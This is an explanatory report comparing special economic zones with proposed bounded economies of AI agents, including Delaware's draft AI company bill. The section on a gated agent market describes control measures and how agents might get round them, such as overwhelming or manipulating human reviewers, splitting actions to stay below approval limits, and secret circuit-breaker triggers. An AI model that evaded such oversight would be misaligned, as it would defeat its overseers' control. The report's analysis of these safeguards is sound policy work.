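# What special economic zones show about governing bounded economies of AI agents

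## What is a special economic zone, and why compare it with an economy of AI agents?

A special economic zone is a defined area inside a country where customs, tax or business law differs from the law in the rest of the country. Governments set zones up mostly to attract investment, which they hope will bring jobs, exports and new industries. A firm that moves in usually pays no duty on at least some of its imports, often pays little or no profit tax, gets its permits faster, and has access to roads and power lines that may be missing nearby. UNCTAD's *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 World Investment Report from the United Nations trade and development body, requires a zone to have a clearly marked area, a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, and infrastructure support. Most industrial parks and science parks fail the second condition because their tenants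 are subject to the same law as everyone else.

The World Bank's *Special Economic Zones* (2017), a review of zone performance in emerging economies, lists a management body among the defining features of a zone. This zone operator, which may be a public agency or a private company, provides services to the tenant firms and represents them in dealings with government. *Special Economic Zones and How to Tax Them* (Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers, 2026), a guidance note from the International Monetary Fund, puts the share of zones that are privately owned and managed at about 44 percent worldwide, and at 63 percent without China, Vietnam and South Korea. Even private zones need a government to approve and regulate them.

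Names for these zones vary from country to country and officials use them loosely, but it helps to distinguish four kinds. In a free trade zone, traders can store, handle or re-export goods without paying import duty. The typical one is a fenced cluster of warehouses beside a port or airport. An export processing zone also has factories, which import materials duty-free and export the goods they make from them. A broad special economic zone covers many industries, sells both at home and abroad, and changes more of the law, such as the rules on foreign ownership, land or employment. Financial free zones handle no cargo and replace more of the law than the other three kinds. The Dubai International Financial Centre, which dates from 2004, has its own commercial law and English-language courts, but the criminal law of the United Arab Emirates still applies there.

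### From Shannon to Shenzhen

Polner and Kagawa (2018), in *Addressing challenges related to Customs controls in free zones*, trace free ports to 167 BC, when the Roman Senate made the island of Delos one. Accounts differ on when the modern form began. The World Bank's review dates it to the Brooklyn Navy Yard in 1937, but Polner and Kagawa, who wrote as staff of the World Customs Organization (WCO), follow the more common view that it began at Shannon, in Ireland, in 1959. Shannon's airport had depended on refuelling stops, and the Irish government wanted a new use for the site because jets could fly further without stopping. India opened a zone at Kandla in 1965, and by 1973 Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia had also opened zones.

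China originally set up a handful of very large zones for a different purpose, which according to UNCTAD was to pilot economic reforms. One of them was Shenzhen, which became a special economic zone in 1980. The government could try out market rules there while the rest of the country kept its planned economy. By 1992, according to an essay in Cato Unbound, the capitals of all the interior provinces had special status too, so the status was no longer very unusual.

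People still promote zones as test beds. China Daily's *Experts* (2026) reports that Matthew Stephenson, who heads the World Free Zones Organization, argued at a meeting in Hangzhou in September 2026 that zones can incubate new policies and technologies. His organization exists to support zones, so this is advocacy. Still, using zones as test beds comes closest to what some researchers now want for AI agents.

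No exact census of special economic zones exists, and totals depend heavily on what counts as a zone, which makes it harder to generalise about them. Aliu and colleagues give 79 zones in 1975 and over 6,000 today. UNCTAD found 5,383 in 147 economies in 2019. According to fDi Intelligence, a trade publication, the World Free Zones Organization counts more than 7,000, while the advisory firm Adrianople Group counts 4,921 after excluding zones with a single tenant. For China alone, UNCTAD lists 2,543 zones, about twice the 1,305 shown on the map that Aliu and colleagues use.

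### Two boundaries, one for goods and one for law

A zone can have a customs boundary, which determines when goods are subject to duty, and a legal boundary, which determines which rules apply to a firm. The two boundaries need not follow the same line.

The international rules for the goods boundary come from the Revised Kyoto Convention, a WCO treaty on customs procedure. Its chapter on free zones, in the WCO's *Specific Annex D* (2008), defines a free zone as part of a country's territory where goods count as outside the customs territory "insofar as import duties and taxes are concerned". Goods in the zone are still inside the country for other purposes, so Polner and Kagawa conclude that inspections, seizures and other border controls should continue as usual.

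Some governments instead treat the zone as outside the customs territory altogether, and Polner and Kagawa mention countries that deny their own customs service any jurisdiction over goods inside. The WCO rejected this "extraterritorial" reading in a 2019 research paper, and *Free Trade Zones, Trans-shipment and Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2025), from the secretariat of CITES, the wildlife trade convention, repeats the point. The confusion is understandable, because Shadikhodjaev's *International regulation of free zones* (2011), a legal analysis, also finds some "exterritorial" elements in the customs convention. As of 2018, very few of the convention's 115 parties had accepted the annex that contains the free zone chapter, so the chapter bound few countries.

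Where the chapter applies, it gives customs strong powers of control but keeps routine procedures light. Customs sets the arrangements for control, including requirements for the zone's construction and layout, and may check the goods at any time. The WCO text recommends that customs require no deposit against duty that might fall due, and no separate declaration when goods arrive directly from abroad with adequate papers. Owners may sort and repack the goods, sell them to each other and, save in exceptional circumstances, leave them in the zone indefinitely, whereas the authorities set a maximum stay in an ordinary customs warehouse. Control therefore relies largely on the accounts firms keep of what comes in and goes out, which officers spot-check against the goods in the zone.

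The law boundary applies to firms and has no gate. A company with zone status benefits from the zone's rules on ownership, employment or tax wherever its trucks are. It crosses the boundary when it signs a contract with a customer outside, or books a profit inside that it earned elsewhere. This kind of boundary does not need land. Mauritius never confined its export processing "zone" to a particular place, and Seychelles grants its trade zone licence to qualifying companies instead of to an area. UNCTAD found nearly 8,400 single-firm "free points" around the world, modelled on Mexico's maquiladora factories, but left them out of its count of zones because they have no marked area. They are still relevant to AI agents because software has no cargo or fixed address, so a status that comes with a licence is a closer precedent than a fenced dock.

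### What the customs boundary is worth to a cheat

Suppose a country charges a 20 percent duty on imported machine parts. A trader can ship a $100 part from abroad into a free trade zone there without owing duty, and owes nothing if the part then goes on to a third country. If the trader sells it to a domestic buyer, the part goes through customs as it leaves the zone, and $20 is due. Aliu and colleagues recommend charging the standard tariff on such sales and using the standard rules to value the goods.

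The part is the same in every case, and only its actual or recorded destination differs. A trader who can get it to a domestic buyer while the records show a re-export keeps the $20, or $200,000 on a container of 10,000 parts. A trader can also cheat partially by declaring the part at $60, paying $12 and keeping $8.

A firm can also collect money by moving goods into the zone. Some goods qualify for a refund of import duty when they leave the country, and under the WCO text they qualify as soon as they enter a free zone. Suppose a home firm has already paid the $20 duty on its part. It moves the part into the zone and gets the $20 back. If the part then returns to the home market unrecorded, the firm has both the part and the refund.

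When customs rarely checks for undeclared parts, penalties have to be many times the duty to deter cheating. Suppose an honest trader pays a $20 duty on a $100 part. If customs catches a fraction *p* of undeclared parts and charges the duty plus a fine *F* on each, a cheat expects to pay *p* × (20 + *F*) per part. If customs catches one part in ten, cheating costs more than declaring the part only when the fine exceeds $180. If it catches one in fifty, the fine has to exceed $980. These rates are invented, and real smugglers also risk losing the goods or going to prison.

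This can happen even in a well-run zone, because the same $20 difference in duty that attracts honest traders also tempts dishonest ones. A government can reduce the temptation by lowering the duty. At a rate of 5 percent the difference is only $5, and at zero it disappears, but so does the customs reason for having a zone.

### Agents, principals and a bounded economy

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, such as buying, selling or signing up for services, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or company it acts for. When agents with different principals meet, they start to trade. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, gives the example of two people whose assistants are both trying to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistants negotiate, and one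 gives way in return for a payment in a special agent currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

A bounded agent economy is a set of markets where AI agents trade under special rules, with controlled links to the human economy. These links, called conversion points, are where money, goods, data or actions pass between the two economies. In the holiday example, the side payment between assistants can stay inside the agent economy, but the booking has to cross into the human one because the hotel expects ordinary money and a person will stay there.

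Tomašev and colleagues, who call such economies "sandbox economies", classify them by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if someone designed it for a purpose, such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it is a by-product of many people adopting agents. Its permeability is how far events inside affect the outside, and the reverse. All four combinations are possible. An intentional, impermeable economy works as a laboratory. The early sandbox proposals were for an intentional economy with openings to the outside. An emergent economy might stay partly separate by accident, if people and agents found it awkward to do business with each other. If an emergent economy is fully permeable, agents are in practice taking part in the existing human economy, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that the world is drifting towards something like this.

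A boundary around an economy of AI agents is meant to contain harm. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for a person to review, and a crash in their markets could spread to everyone else's. These are reasons for a tight boundary, but in the paper's words, "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents create value for people by buying things people want and dealing with ordinary businesses, so some transactions have to cross the boundary. Similarly, nobody would use a free trade zone if goods could never leave it.

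Once things can cross the boundary, the $20 problem returns in another form. A public programme might give agents credits for $100 of computing, on condition that they spend them on medical research. Outside, people would pay $80 for the same computing without conditions. A principal with no research to do could therefore gain $80 by getting the credits, or what they buy, across the boundary. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger in general terms and suggest rules, with some human oversight, for exchange between agent currencies and ordinary money. Customs officers have long experience of whether rules of this kind hold.

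Permeability results from human choices, but no single actor controls it. A marketplace with strict conversion rules achieves little if its users can take their agents to another marketplace with looser ones. Host governments face a similar problem because they compete for the same investors.

### How the parts match

| Feature of a zone | What it does there | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
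| Fence and customs gate | Brings goods to a place where officers can check them and charge duty | Conversion points, such as a currency exchange, a payment to a human business or a transfer of data |
| Stock records | Let customs compare what came in with what went out | Transaction logs that an auditor can read |
| Zone operator | Runs the site, serves the tenants and speaks for them | The company or public body that runs the marketplace and its register of agents |
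| Licence | Admits a firm to the zone's rules | A registration or digital credential that the issuer can revoke |
| Currency | Usually ordinary money, with few limits on exchange | Ordinary money or a special agent currency |
| Tenant firm | Trades under the zone's rules | The principal, acting through its agents |
| Host government | Writes the zone's law and can amend it | The government, or governments, with power over the operator, the principals and the computers |

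Some rows match less closely than others. Few zones issue a currency, so they offer little direct evidence about currencies. A zone also lies in a single country, while an agent marketplace might have its operator, servers and users in three different countries.

The comparison is only an analogy, so facts about Shannon or Shenzhen prove nothing about software. Zones and agent economies may share a structure in which rules differ across a boundary, traffic has to cross it, and anyone who crosses on terms they aren't entitled to can profit. Where that structure has repeatedly produced a particular failure in zones, there is reason to look for the same failure among agents. There is much less reason to expect it at the same rate, and some evidence from zones may not apply to agents at all.

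Nobody seems to have compared special economic zones with economies of AI agents in print. Tomašev and colleagues use other precedents. They treat high-frequency trading, where algorithms trade in fractions of a second, as a warning about speed, and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse to which automated trading contributed. From community currencies, which local groups issue to encourage local exchange, they take the idea of money designed for a purpose. They also recommend pilots in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a regulator relaxes some rules for a few firms for a limited time. These precedents are sensible, but each covers only part of the design. High-frequency traders work inside the ordinary financial system, community currencies are mostly small, and a sandbox is meant to end before any firm builds a business model on its exemptions. Zones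 have operated for decades with real money at stake, long enough for smugglers to find ways past customs, accountants to learn how to use the zone's laws, and tenant firms to gain allies in government.

### What would count as steerable, and what as a haven

A bounded economy is steerable if outside authorities can still correct it. To do that, they must be able to see what happens in it, change its rules, and stop activity. On paper, the WCO's free zone chapter provides for all three powers. Customs may check goods at any time, national law determines which goods and operations a zone may admit, and a zone may be closed if owners get enough time to move their goods. These powers must also work in practice. Authorities learn nothing from a right to inspect that they never use, and it is doubtful whether a parliament can change a zone law if it has not dared to in thirty years.

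A haven is a zone that people use to escape rules that outside authorities are trying to enforce. Low tax does not by itself make a zone a haven from its host government, because that government chose the low rate and is not trying to collect more. The same zone may well be a haven from another country's tax office if a firm in that country books its profits in the zone to avoid tax that the office is trying to collect.

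A zone can therefore be both steerable and a haven. A host government may hold every power over its zone and leave those powers unused, because foreigners bear the harm and the government collects the fees. An agent marketplace could likewise be fully under the control of an operator or a government that doesn't want to look at what happens there. So for any zone, we need evidence on whether the authorities who bear the harm could correct it, and whether the people inside came for the zone's stated purpose or to escape someone's rules.

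## Which bounded agent economies have been proposed or set up?

AI agents already do business in the ordinary economy with no boundary around them. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An AI agent called Luna runs it, choosing stock, setting prices and hiring staff. According to Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, the chair of a state committee on AI said in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving agents access to stock trading platforms.

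Most bounded agent economies are still proposals. Researchers have designed markets in which the software limits what agents can do. Governments have mostly proposed a special legal status for companies that use agents, which may leave those companies free to trade anywhere.

### A currency, a register and three tiers of oversight

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each user's agent the same starting amount of the agent currency. Agents would then bid for scarce resources, such as computing power, access to a private dataset or a place at the front of a queue, and the bids would set the prices. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who wanted auctions to end with nobody preferring another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

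A separate currency also partly insulates the human economy from the agent market. If prices collapse inside the market, agents lose agent currency, but nobody's bank balance changes until someone tries to convert. People would still sometimes need to convert money at the supervised exchange, for instance to buy an agent more computing or to give it a budget for purchases in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues leave open who would run the exchange and what rate it would use.

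The rules for buying credits strongly affect whether users who start with equal budgets stay equal. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each, and anyone can buy more for a dollar apiece. A user who spends $900 can then bid with 1,000 credits against the other's 100. A limit of 20 purchased credits per user would keep the difference to 120 against 100. Tomašev and colleagues mention a similar principle from community currencies, under which people can exchange the currency only up to a low limit or not at all. But a limit at the official exchange would not stop the richer user from paying the other $50 to bid on the richer user's behalf, and the exchange would have no record of that payment.

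To enforce any limit, the operator must be able to tell agents apart. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which are digital certificates with the issuer's cryptographic signature. A marketplace could issue one to a selling agent as proof of its completed sales. The seller can then show it to a buyer's agent, which can check that the marketplace signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The buyer must still decide whether to trust the marketplace, because a valid signature doesn't show how carefully the marketplace verified the sales.

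Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that each agent could have a permanent identifier that works across platforms and links to a file with the keys needed to check its signatures. An agent created for a single task could instead use a disposable identifier that needs no registration and would not by itself reveal the agent's principal. If every user receives an equal starting amount, people have a reason to pose as many users, since someone with 1,000 false identities would collect 1,000 shares. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore require proof that each claim belongs to a different person, perhaps from an iris scan or from other verified people who know them.

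Registration helps enforce rules only if losing it puts an agent at a disadvantage. Regulators could revoke the credentials of an agent that breaks the rules, and the paper raises the possibility of making it illegal to deal with unregistered agents. Without such a ban, an expelled agent could keep dealing with anyone who didn't ask for credentials.

Oversight would have three tiers. Automated monitors would watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider danger. Automated adjudicators would handle the flagged cases and could temporarily freeze an account or transaction while they collected the relevant records. Human experts would review only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. All three tiers would depend on a tamper-proof ledger of every agent's actions and on audit trails in a standard format that people and software can read.

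This arrangement deals with the problem of speed, because software can freeze a payment before a person has read the first alert. Its weakness is that the human experts see only the cases the software passes up to them. If the software doesn't recognise a new form of collusion, no case reaches the experts and the market looks healthy. Customs officers partly solve the same problem by spot-checking goods that nobody has flagged. The experts could likewise check a random sample of ordinary trades, but the three-tier plan doesn't include this.

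Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property because even a well-run market can control only the trade that passes through it. If most agents trade on open platforms, a crash there will reach the human economy however strict one operator's exchange is. Reducing permeability would therefore take coordination among many operators, users and governments.

### A market with a gate on every channel

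*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a tighter boundary to guard against a larger danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do, but the paper argues that it might first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents that delegate work to each other. For example, one agent might search for market news, another pull figures from company filings and a third analyse them, together producing a financial report that none could write alone. Developers who test each model separately could miss an ability that only the group has. The paper therefore proposes containing the market where the agents meet.

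Agents in this market would have no direct access to the open internet, real financial systems or critical infrastructure. Outside data would come in through vetted gateways. Inside, agents could negotiate and trade with each other under the market's rules. If an agent tried to make a payment, run code or send a message outside, a person would have to verify the action before it took effect. The paper proposes that the operator define, monitor and gate every input and output channel, rather than separate the market completely.

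The remaining difficulty, which the paper calls "the leakage problem", is that every channel that makes the market useful is also a possible route for harm. Human approval helps only while the volume is low. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action can check 480 in an eight-hour day, so a market that sends out a million actions a day would need more than 2,000 reviewers. The paper concedes that a capable group of agents might overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. An operator would probably have to reserve human approval for large or unusual actions, which would give agents a reason to split large actions into small ones.

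Several other controls are meant to catch what the gate misses. Before an agent enters, the operator would link its cryptographic identity to its owner's verified legal identity, and would do the same for any agents that agent creates. An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on high-stakes tasks, and would lose it if an independent overseer found malice or negligence. Circuit breakers would respond to sudden surges in activity by raising transaction costs, slowing particular agents or, in extreme cases, pausing all nonessential activity. The operator would keep some of the trigger points secret, because agents that knew them could stay just below them.

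Stopping an agent is also harder than switching off one program, because it may have delegated parts of its task to other agents that would keep working. The paper therefore proposes a record of every delegated process, so that overseers can halt them together. It acknowledges that many of its proposed measures still need to be developed, and recommends starting with prototypes for narrow uses.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

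Delaware is the legal home of nearly 2.3 million businesses, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Most of its scheme for companies run by AI agents is not law. The enacted part is a resolution, the Delaware General Assembly's *HJR 7* (2025), which the governor signed on 23 July 2025. It directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox for AI agents. The rules are in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June 2026. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by 19 November. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027.

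The draft bill would create a new type of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), with an AI agent as its manager and exactly one owner, called the member. The company could make contracts, hold property and be sued in its own name. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do, although the draft excludes banking. When a reporter asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" and added that he did not think a company would try it.

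An applicant to the sandbox must be an organisation formed under Delaware law. It submits a test plan, proof of enough capital, a plan for winding down, and a list of the state rules it wants waived. The committee in charge cannot waive a rule if the agency that enforces it objects. Criminal and consumer protection law still apply in every case.

The draft's tightest limit on trade comes from its definition of an entity. An AIC in the sandbox may test its service only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the definition excludes individuals. Under a literal reading, an AIC could sell software to a hospital or a city government but not to an individual. It would also have to tell each counterparty that the test is temporary and that the owner has a liability shield. The draft sets no comparable limit on money or data. An AIC would earn ordinary dollars, and a business that bought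 its software could resell it to anyone.

Geography is a weaker limit. The stated purpose is access to the Delaware market, but the draft does not require counterparties to be based there. The committee could also make agreements with other American or foreign regulators that let participants operate in those regulators' territory.

### Who pays when the agent causes harm

The draft makes an AIC liable for its own debts. The member is not responsible for what the company does, provided the company had adequate capital at the time. The member loses this protection by using the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or by allowing business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose.

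Adequate capital means, among other things, that assets exceed debts plus a minimum amount, which the Secretary of State would set. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has $150,000 in cash and owes $40,000. Its assets exceed the required $140,000, so it passes that part of the test. If its agent then causes $2 million of damage, under the liability shield the victims could claim only against the company, which has $150,000 and already owes $40,000 to other creditors.

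But another clause requires the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and creditors may enforce that duty. After the accident the company owes $2.04 million, so it would need more than $2.14 million in assets to pass the test again. Taken literally, the clause would require the member to add about $1.99 million, nearly the whole loss. A court would have to reconcile this with the shield, which says that the member does not owe the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise".

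Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the shield excessively generous in remarks to the Financial Times, as reported in TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The legal scholar Ann Lipton doubts that it would protect owners as intended, according to Jenkins (2026), who writes a blog for corporate lawyers. Supporters reply that an injured party can at least sue a company that has its own name and assets. Whether that is enough depends heavily on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves blank.

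### Who would run the sandbox, and who wrote its rules

A committee of ten voting members would admit companies and oversee them. The Secretary of State would chair it and appoint two members, and the governor would appoint four. The other three would be the Attorney General, the state's Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. Four legislators would attend without a vote. The Secretary of State, or someone she designates, would also handle daily supervision as administrator.

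The administrator could see much more of the scheme than the public could. The AI manager must document each of its actions in a signed record, and the owner must keep the business records of the test, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after it ends. The administrator may demand any of these records and share them with other authorities at home and abroad. Under the draft, Delaware's freedom of information law would not apply to records that regulators obtain, so the public could not see them.

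The administrator could also suspend a company at once and order its dissolution on reasonable grounds, including harm to the state or its residents. An applicant must swear that it has the technical ability to terminate its agent. Each test may last up to 24 months, the sandbox lasts 30, and the act expires 36 months after enactment unless legislators extend it. The committee's final report is due up to six months after the last test ends, so legislators may have to vote on an extension before they receive it. The draft also lets legislators amend or repeal the company law at any time, and any change would apply to every existing AIC.

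Several people and groups helped write the rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) records that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez formed a group to work out a structure, and that a commission subcommittee planned to turn its ideas into legislation. Zeberkiewicz, a lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, drafted most of the bill. Spotlight Delaware could not determine whether any large company had asked for the scheme.

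In July 2026, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai, presented the plan in Fortune in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). In the headline of a version dated a day earlier, the Secretary of State "partners with Norm Ai". PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* describes a public-private partnership led by the company. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, sees a problem with the plan being co-written by the official who would run the scheme and the founder of the company building it.

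The article shows that Norm Ai, an interested company, helped to present the bill as state policy. It does not show that Norm Ai wrote the bill, because the draft is six weeks older than the article. On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, asked the governor for documents on the safety assessments and on industry's role in the plan. TechSpot reports that he warned his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. Congress might therefore end the scheme before Delaware starts it.

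### Dubai, Argentina and Russia

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) already has the legal powers of a zone. In April 2026, it announced that it would become the "world's first AI-Native financial centre", with governance frameworks for AI agents and robots as well as people. The announcement contains none of the promised rules. DIFC forecasts $3.5 billion in economic benefits and 25,000 jobs there, without explaining how it calculated either number. It also cites as an advantage that it is less constrained by older regulation than some other financial centres.

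Since 2023, Regulation 10 of DIFC's data protection law has covered personal data handled by autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It governs how firms use such systems and does not create a separate market for agents. *AI to be embedded into DIFC law, regulation and infrastructure*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, says that the new frameworks will build on this regulation. The article also cites a survey of 12 international financial centres, including DIFC, in which all were adopting AI, mostly for compliance work such as checking customers' identities and detecting fraud. Such work is very different from agents trading with one another.

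As of December 2026, Argentina has a proposal for companies run by AI agents that is not yet law, and Russia has a special legal regime for AI in its Far East that is due to begin in January 2027. Russia's regime is tied to a territory, whereas Argentina's legal status would stay with a company wherever it operates, like the trade zone licence in Seychelles. Unless the law also limits whom such a company may deal with, it could use its status with customers anywhere who accept its contracts.

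A regional regime suits robots and vehicles, which officials can find within the region, better than it suits software. A software agent on a server in Vladivostok can serve customers in Moscow as easily as local ones, so a regional boundary contains it only if the rules also cover where its customers are and what it may do for them.

### Which of them are bounded in fact

The table covers the three schemes whose terms are specific enough to compare, though Dubai's scheme is still missing most of its terms.

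| | Gated market | Delaware's AIC | Dubai's DIFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Research proposal | Draft bill, after an enacted resolution | Announcement, plus a 2023 data regulation |
| Who may enter | Certified agents with a verified legal owner | Organisations formed in Delaware, after approval | Firms admitted to the centre; no separate entry for agents |
| Who is liable | Left to new law; bonds and insurance would cover some harm | The company, with exceptions that reach its owner | No new rule announced |
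| What may cross the boundary | Only what passes a monitored gate | Trade with organisations; no special limit on money or data | No new limit announced |
| Who supervises | Automated monitors and independent human overseers | A state committee and the Secretary of State | The centre's authorities |
| Who can end it | Overseers can pause the market | The administrator, for one company; state legislators or Congress, for the scheme | The centre's authorities and the host government |

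Only the gated market would be a fully bounded economy, because it would control what enters and leaves, but nobody has built it. DIFC has a legal boundary, but it applies to firms and their disputes. An agent used by a DIFC bank can act on markets abroad, just as the bank's human staff can. Unless the promised frameworks add controls on what agents may do outside DIFC, Dubai will have offered agents favourable legal conditions without putting a boundary around their activity.

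Delaware's draft falls in between. It restricts who may take part, whom they may trade with and for how long, but it does little to contain the effects of a permitted sale. The restrictions are meant to be temporary. Patibanda-Sanchez told a meeting in June that "we want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox" if the tests go well, and she pointed to the revenue the state could earn from a new type of company. The draft already sets an annual tax of $1,000 on each AIC.

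The bill would make that exit simple because it puts the sandbox and the company law in separate chapters. The sandbox chapter contains the time limit on tests, the committee's approval and the ban on dealing with individuals. The company chapter allows any lawful purpose except banking, gives an AIC perpetual duration, and lets a private person own one. If legislators later kept the company chapter and let the sandbox chapter lapse, the liability shield would remain without most of the boundary.

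## Do zones change the economy around them?

Dubai's financial centre forecasts 25,000 jobs from its plans for AI, and Delaware hopes for revenue from a new type of company. Governments have long made similar promises for special economic zones, and economists have had time to check them. Zones directly employ 90 to 100 million people, less than 3 percent of the world's workers, according to an UNCTAD estimate that Aliu and colleagues cite. But this count doesn't show what the rest of the economy gained, because some of those people would have had jobs anyway and zones also affect firms, workers and governments outside them. Economists call the effects outside zones spillovers, and they can be good or bad.

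### How a zone affects people outside it

Zones benefit the economy around them most directly when their tenants buy from local firms. A garment factory may buy thread, packaging and canteen food from firms nearby, which then hire more staff. How much it buys depends on what those firms can make. Aliu and colleagues report that low-tech manufacturers and joint ventures between foreign and local firms tend to buy more locally, while high-tech tenants often can't find suppliers with the specialised skills they need. A government can't easily force tenants to buy locally, because a tax break that depends on local purchases may count as an illegal subsidy under world trade rules.

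People carry knowledge out of the zone. A supervisor who learned quality control in a zone factory may later open a workshop outside, and a local competitor may copy the factory's machines or hire its engineers. This helps the surrounding economy only if firms there have the money and skills to use what they learn.

Tenants also compete with everyone else for land and labour, which raises rents and wages. Landlords and workers gain, but a bakery next to the zone has to pay more without getting the zone's tax break. Sometimes the previous landholders bear part of the cost. *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019) notes that Chinese city governments mostly built development zones on rural land they had expropriated at below-market prices.

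Finally, a zone can fill with firms that moved from nearby and create nothing new, which economists call displacement. If a zone opens in one of two neighbouring districts and reports 1,000 jobs, but 700 of them came with firms that moved from the other district, at most 300 are new.

| | Jobs before | Jobs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| District with the zone | 10,000 | 11,000 | +1,000 |
| Neighbouring district | 10,000 | 9,300 | −700 |
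| Both together | 20,000 | 20,300 | +300 |

The zone operator can truthfully report 1,000 jobs, although the two districts together gained only 300. If the zone's tax breaks cost the government $3 million a year, that is $3,000 a year for each reported job and $10,000 for each new one. If the tenants' orders also supported 200 jobs at suppliers elsewhere in the country, the total gain would be 500.

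Displacement can also happen without any firm moving. An investor who would have built a factory in another province may build it in the zone instead, leaving the country with no more factories than it would have had without the zone. The country may still gain from the change of location, because firms that cluster together can share suppliers and trained workers. Economists call the resulting rise in productivity agglomeration.

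### How economists estimate the effect

Comparing places with and without zones is misleading because governments don't choose sites at random. Lu and colleagues report that in 2004, before a large wave of new zones in China, a typical county that later got one already had about 270 manufacturing firms, compared with about 70 in a typical county that didn't.

Most studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. If employment grew by 12 percent in towns with a zone and by 9 percent over the same years in similar towns without one, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The method removes the influence of any fixed advantage, such as a natural harbour, and of any shock that hits both groups equally, such as a national recession. It assumes that employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the zones.

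The choice of sites can make that assumption false. Chinese officials chose the early zones for their good locations, existing industry and skilled workers. Such places might have grown faster anyway, and the estimate would then include growth the zone didn't cause. A government that puts zones in declining regions creates the opposite bias. Researchers usually check whether the two groups grew in parallel before the zones opened. That helps, but it can't rule out that officials picked a site because they knew a motorway was coming.

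Displacement also distorts estimates of a zone's effect. In the example above, comparing the zone's district with its neighbour gives an effect of 1,000 − (−700) = 1,700 jobs, because each job that moved counts as both a gain in one district and a loss in the other. A comparison with a distant district where nothing changed would give 1,000. To find the net gain of 300, researchers have to measure the neighbour's losses separately.

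### The evidence from China

Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared Chinese municipalities that created zones in earlier rounds with those that created them later. Since both groups eventually got a zone, they probably resemble each other more than they resemble places that never got one, though officials may have chosen the most promising ones first. Wang found that zones increased foreign investment by more than the relocation of firms could explain, and that they did not crowd out domestic investment. Wages also rose by more than the local cost of living. Zones created later brought smaller benefits and larger distortions in firms' choice of location.

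Zones may also raise a city's output without permanently speeding up its growth. *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2016) used data on 276 cities and prefectures from 1988 to 2010. It found that having a state-level zone, which needs the central government's approval, was associated with about 20 percent higher GDP but not with permanently faster growth. The result held in inland provinces, where the government had selected cities by administrative criteria, so it is less likely that officials had chosen cities that were already going to do well.

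Lu and colleagues studied much smaller areas, using censuses of all Chinese manufacturing firms from 2004 and 2008. They compared nearly 4,000 villages inside zones that provincial governments set up in 2006 with about 56,000 other villages in the same counties. They estimate that within two years the zones had raised invested capital by 58 percent, employment by 35 percent, output by 49 percent and the number of firms by 29 percent. Wages rose by 2.9 percent and productivity by 1.5 percent. Firms opening and closing accounted for at least 80 percent of the change in capital, employment and output, while firms that operated throughout the period contributed little.

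So many new arrivals could be a sign of displacement, and Lu and colleagues tested for it. In villages outside a zone but in the same county as one, employment rose by about 7 percent and output by about 12 percent relative to counties without zones, whereas displacement would have reduced both. They then removed from the comparison all villages within 2 kilometres of a zone, then within 4, and so on up to 20. The estimated effect barely changed, but it should have shrunk if the zones had mainly taken firms from their neighbours. Employment also rose by about 15 percent in whole counties with zones, so the zones can't merely have moved jobs between villages in the same county.

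These tests would miss an investor who chose the zone over a distant province. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new firms may have been diverted in this way. They estimate that the programme raised profits and wages by $22.6 billion over three years and gave up $7.0 billion in corporate tax, for a net benefit of $15.6 billion. The true gain is smaller if some of those profits and wages would otherwise have arisen elsewhere in China. The calculation also leaves out other costs, including new roads and power lines, discounts on land and the losses of villagers who were paid less than the market price for their land.

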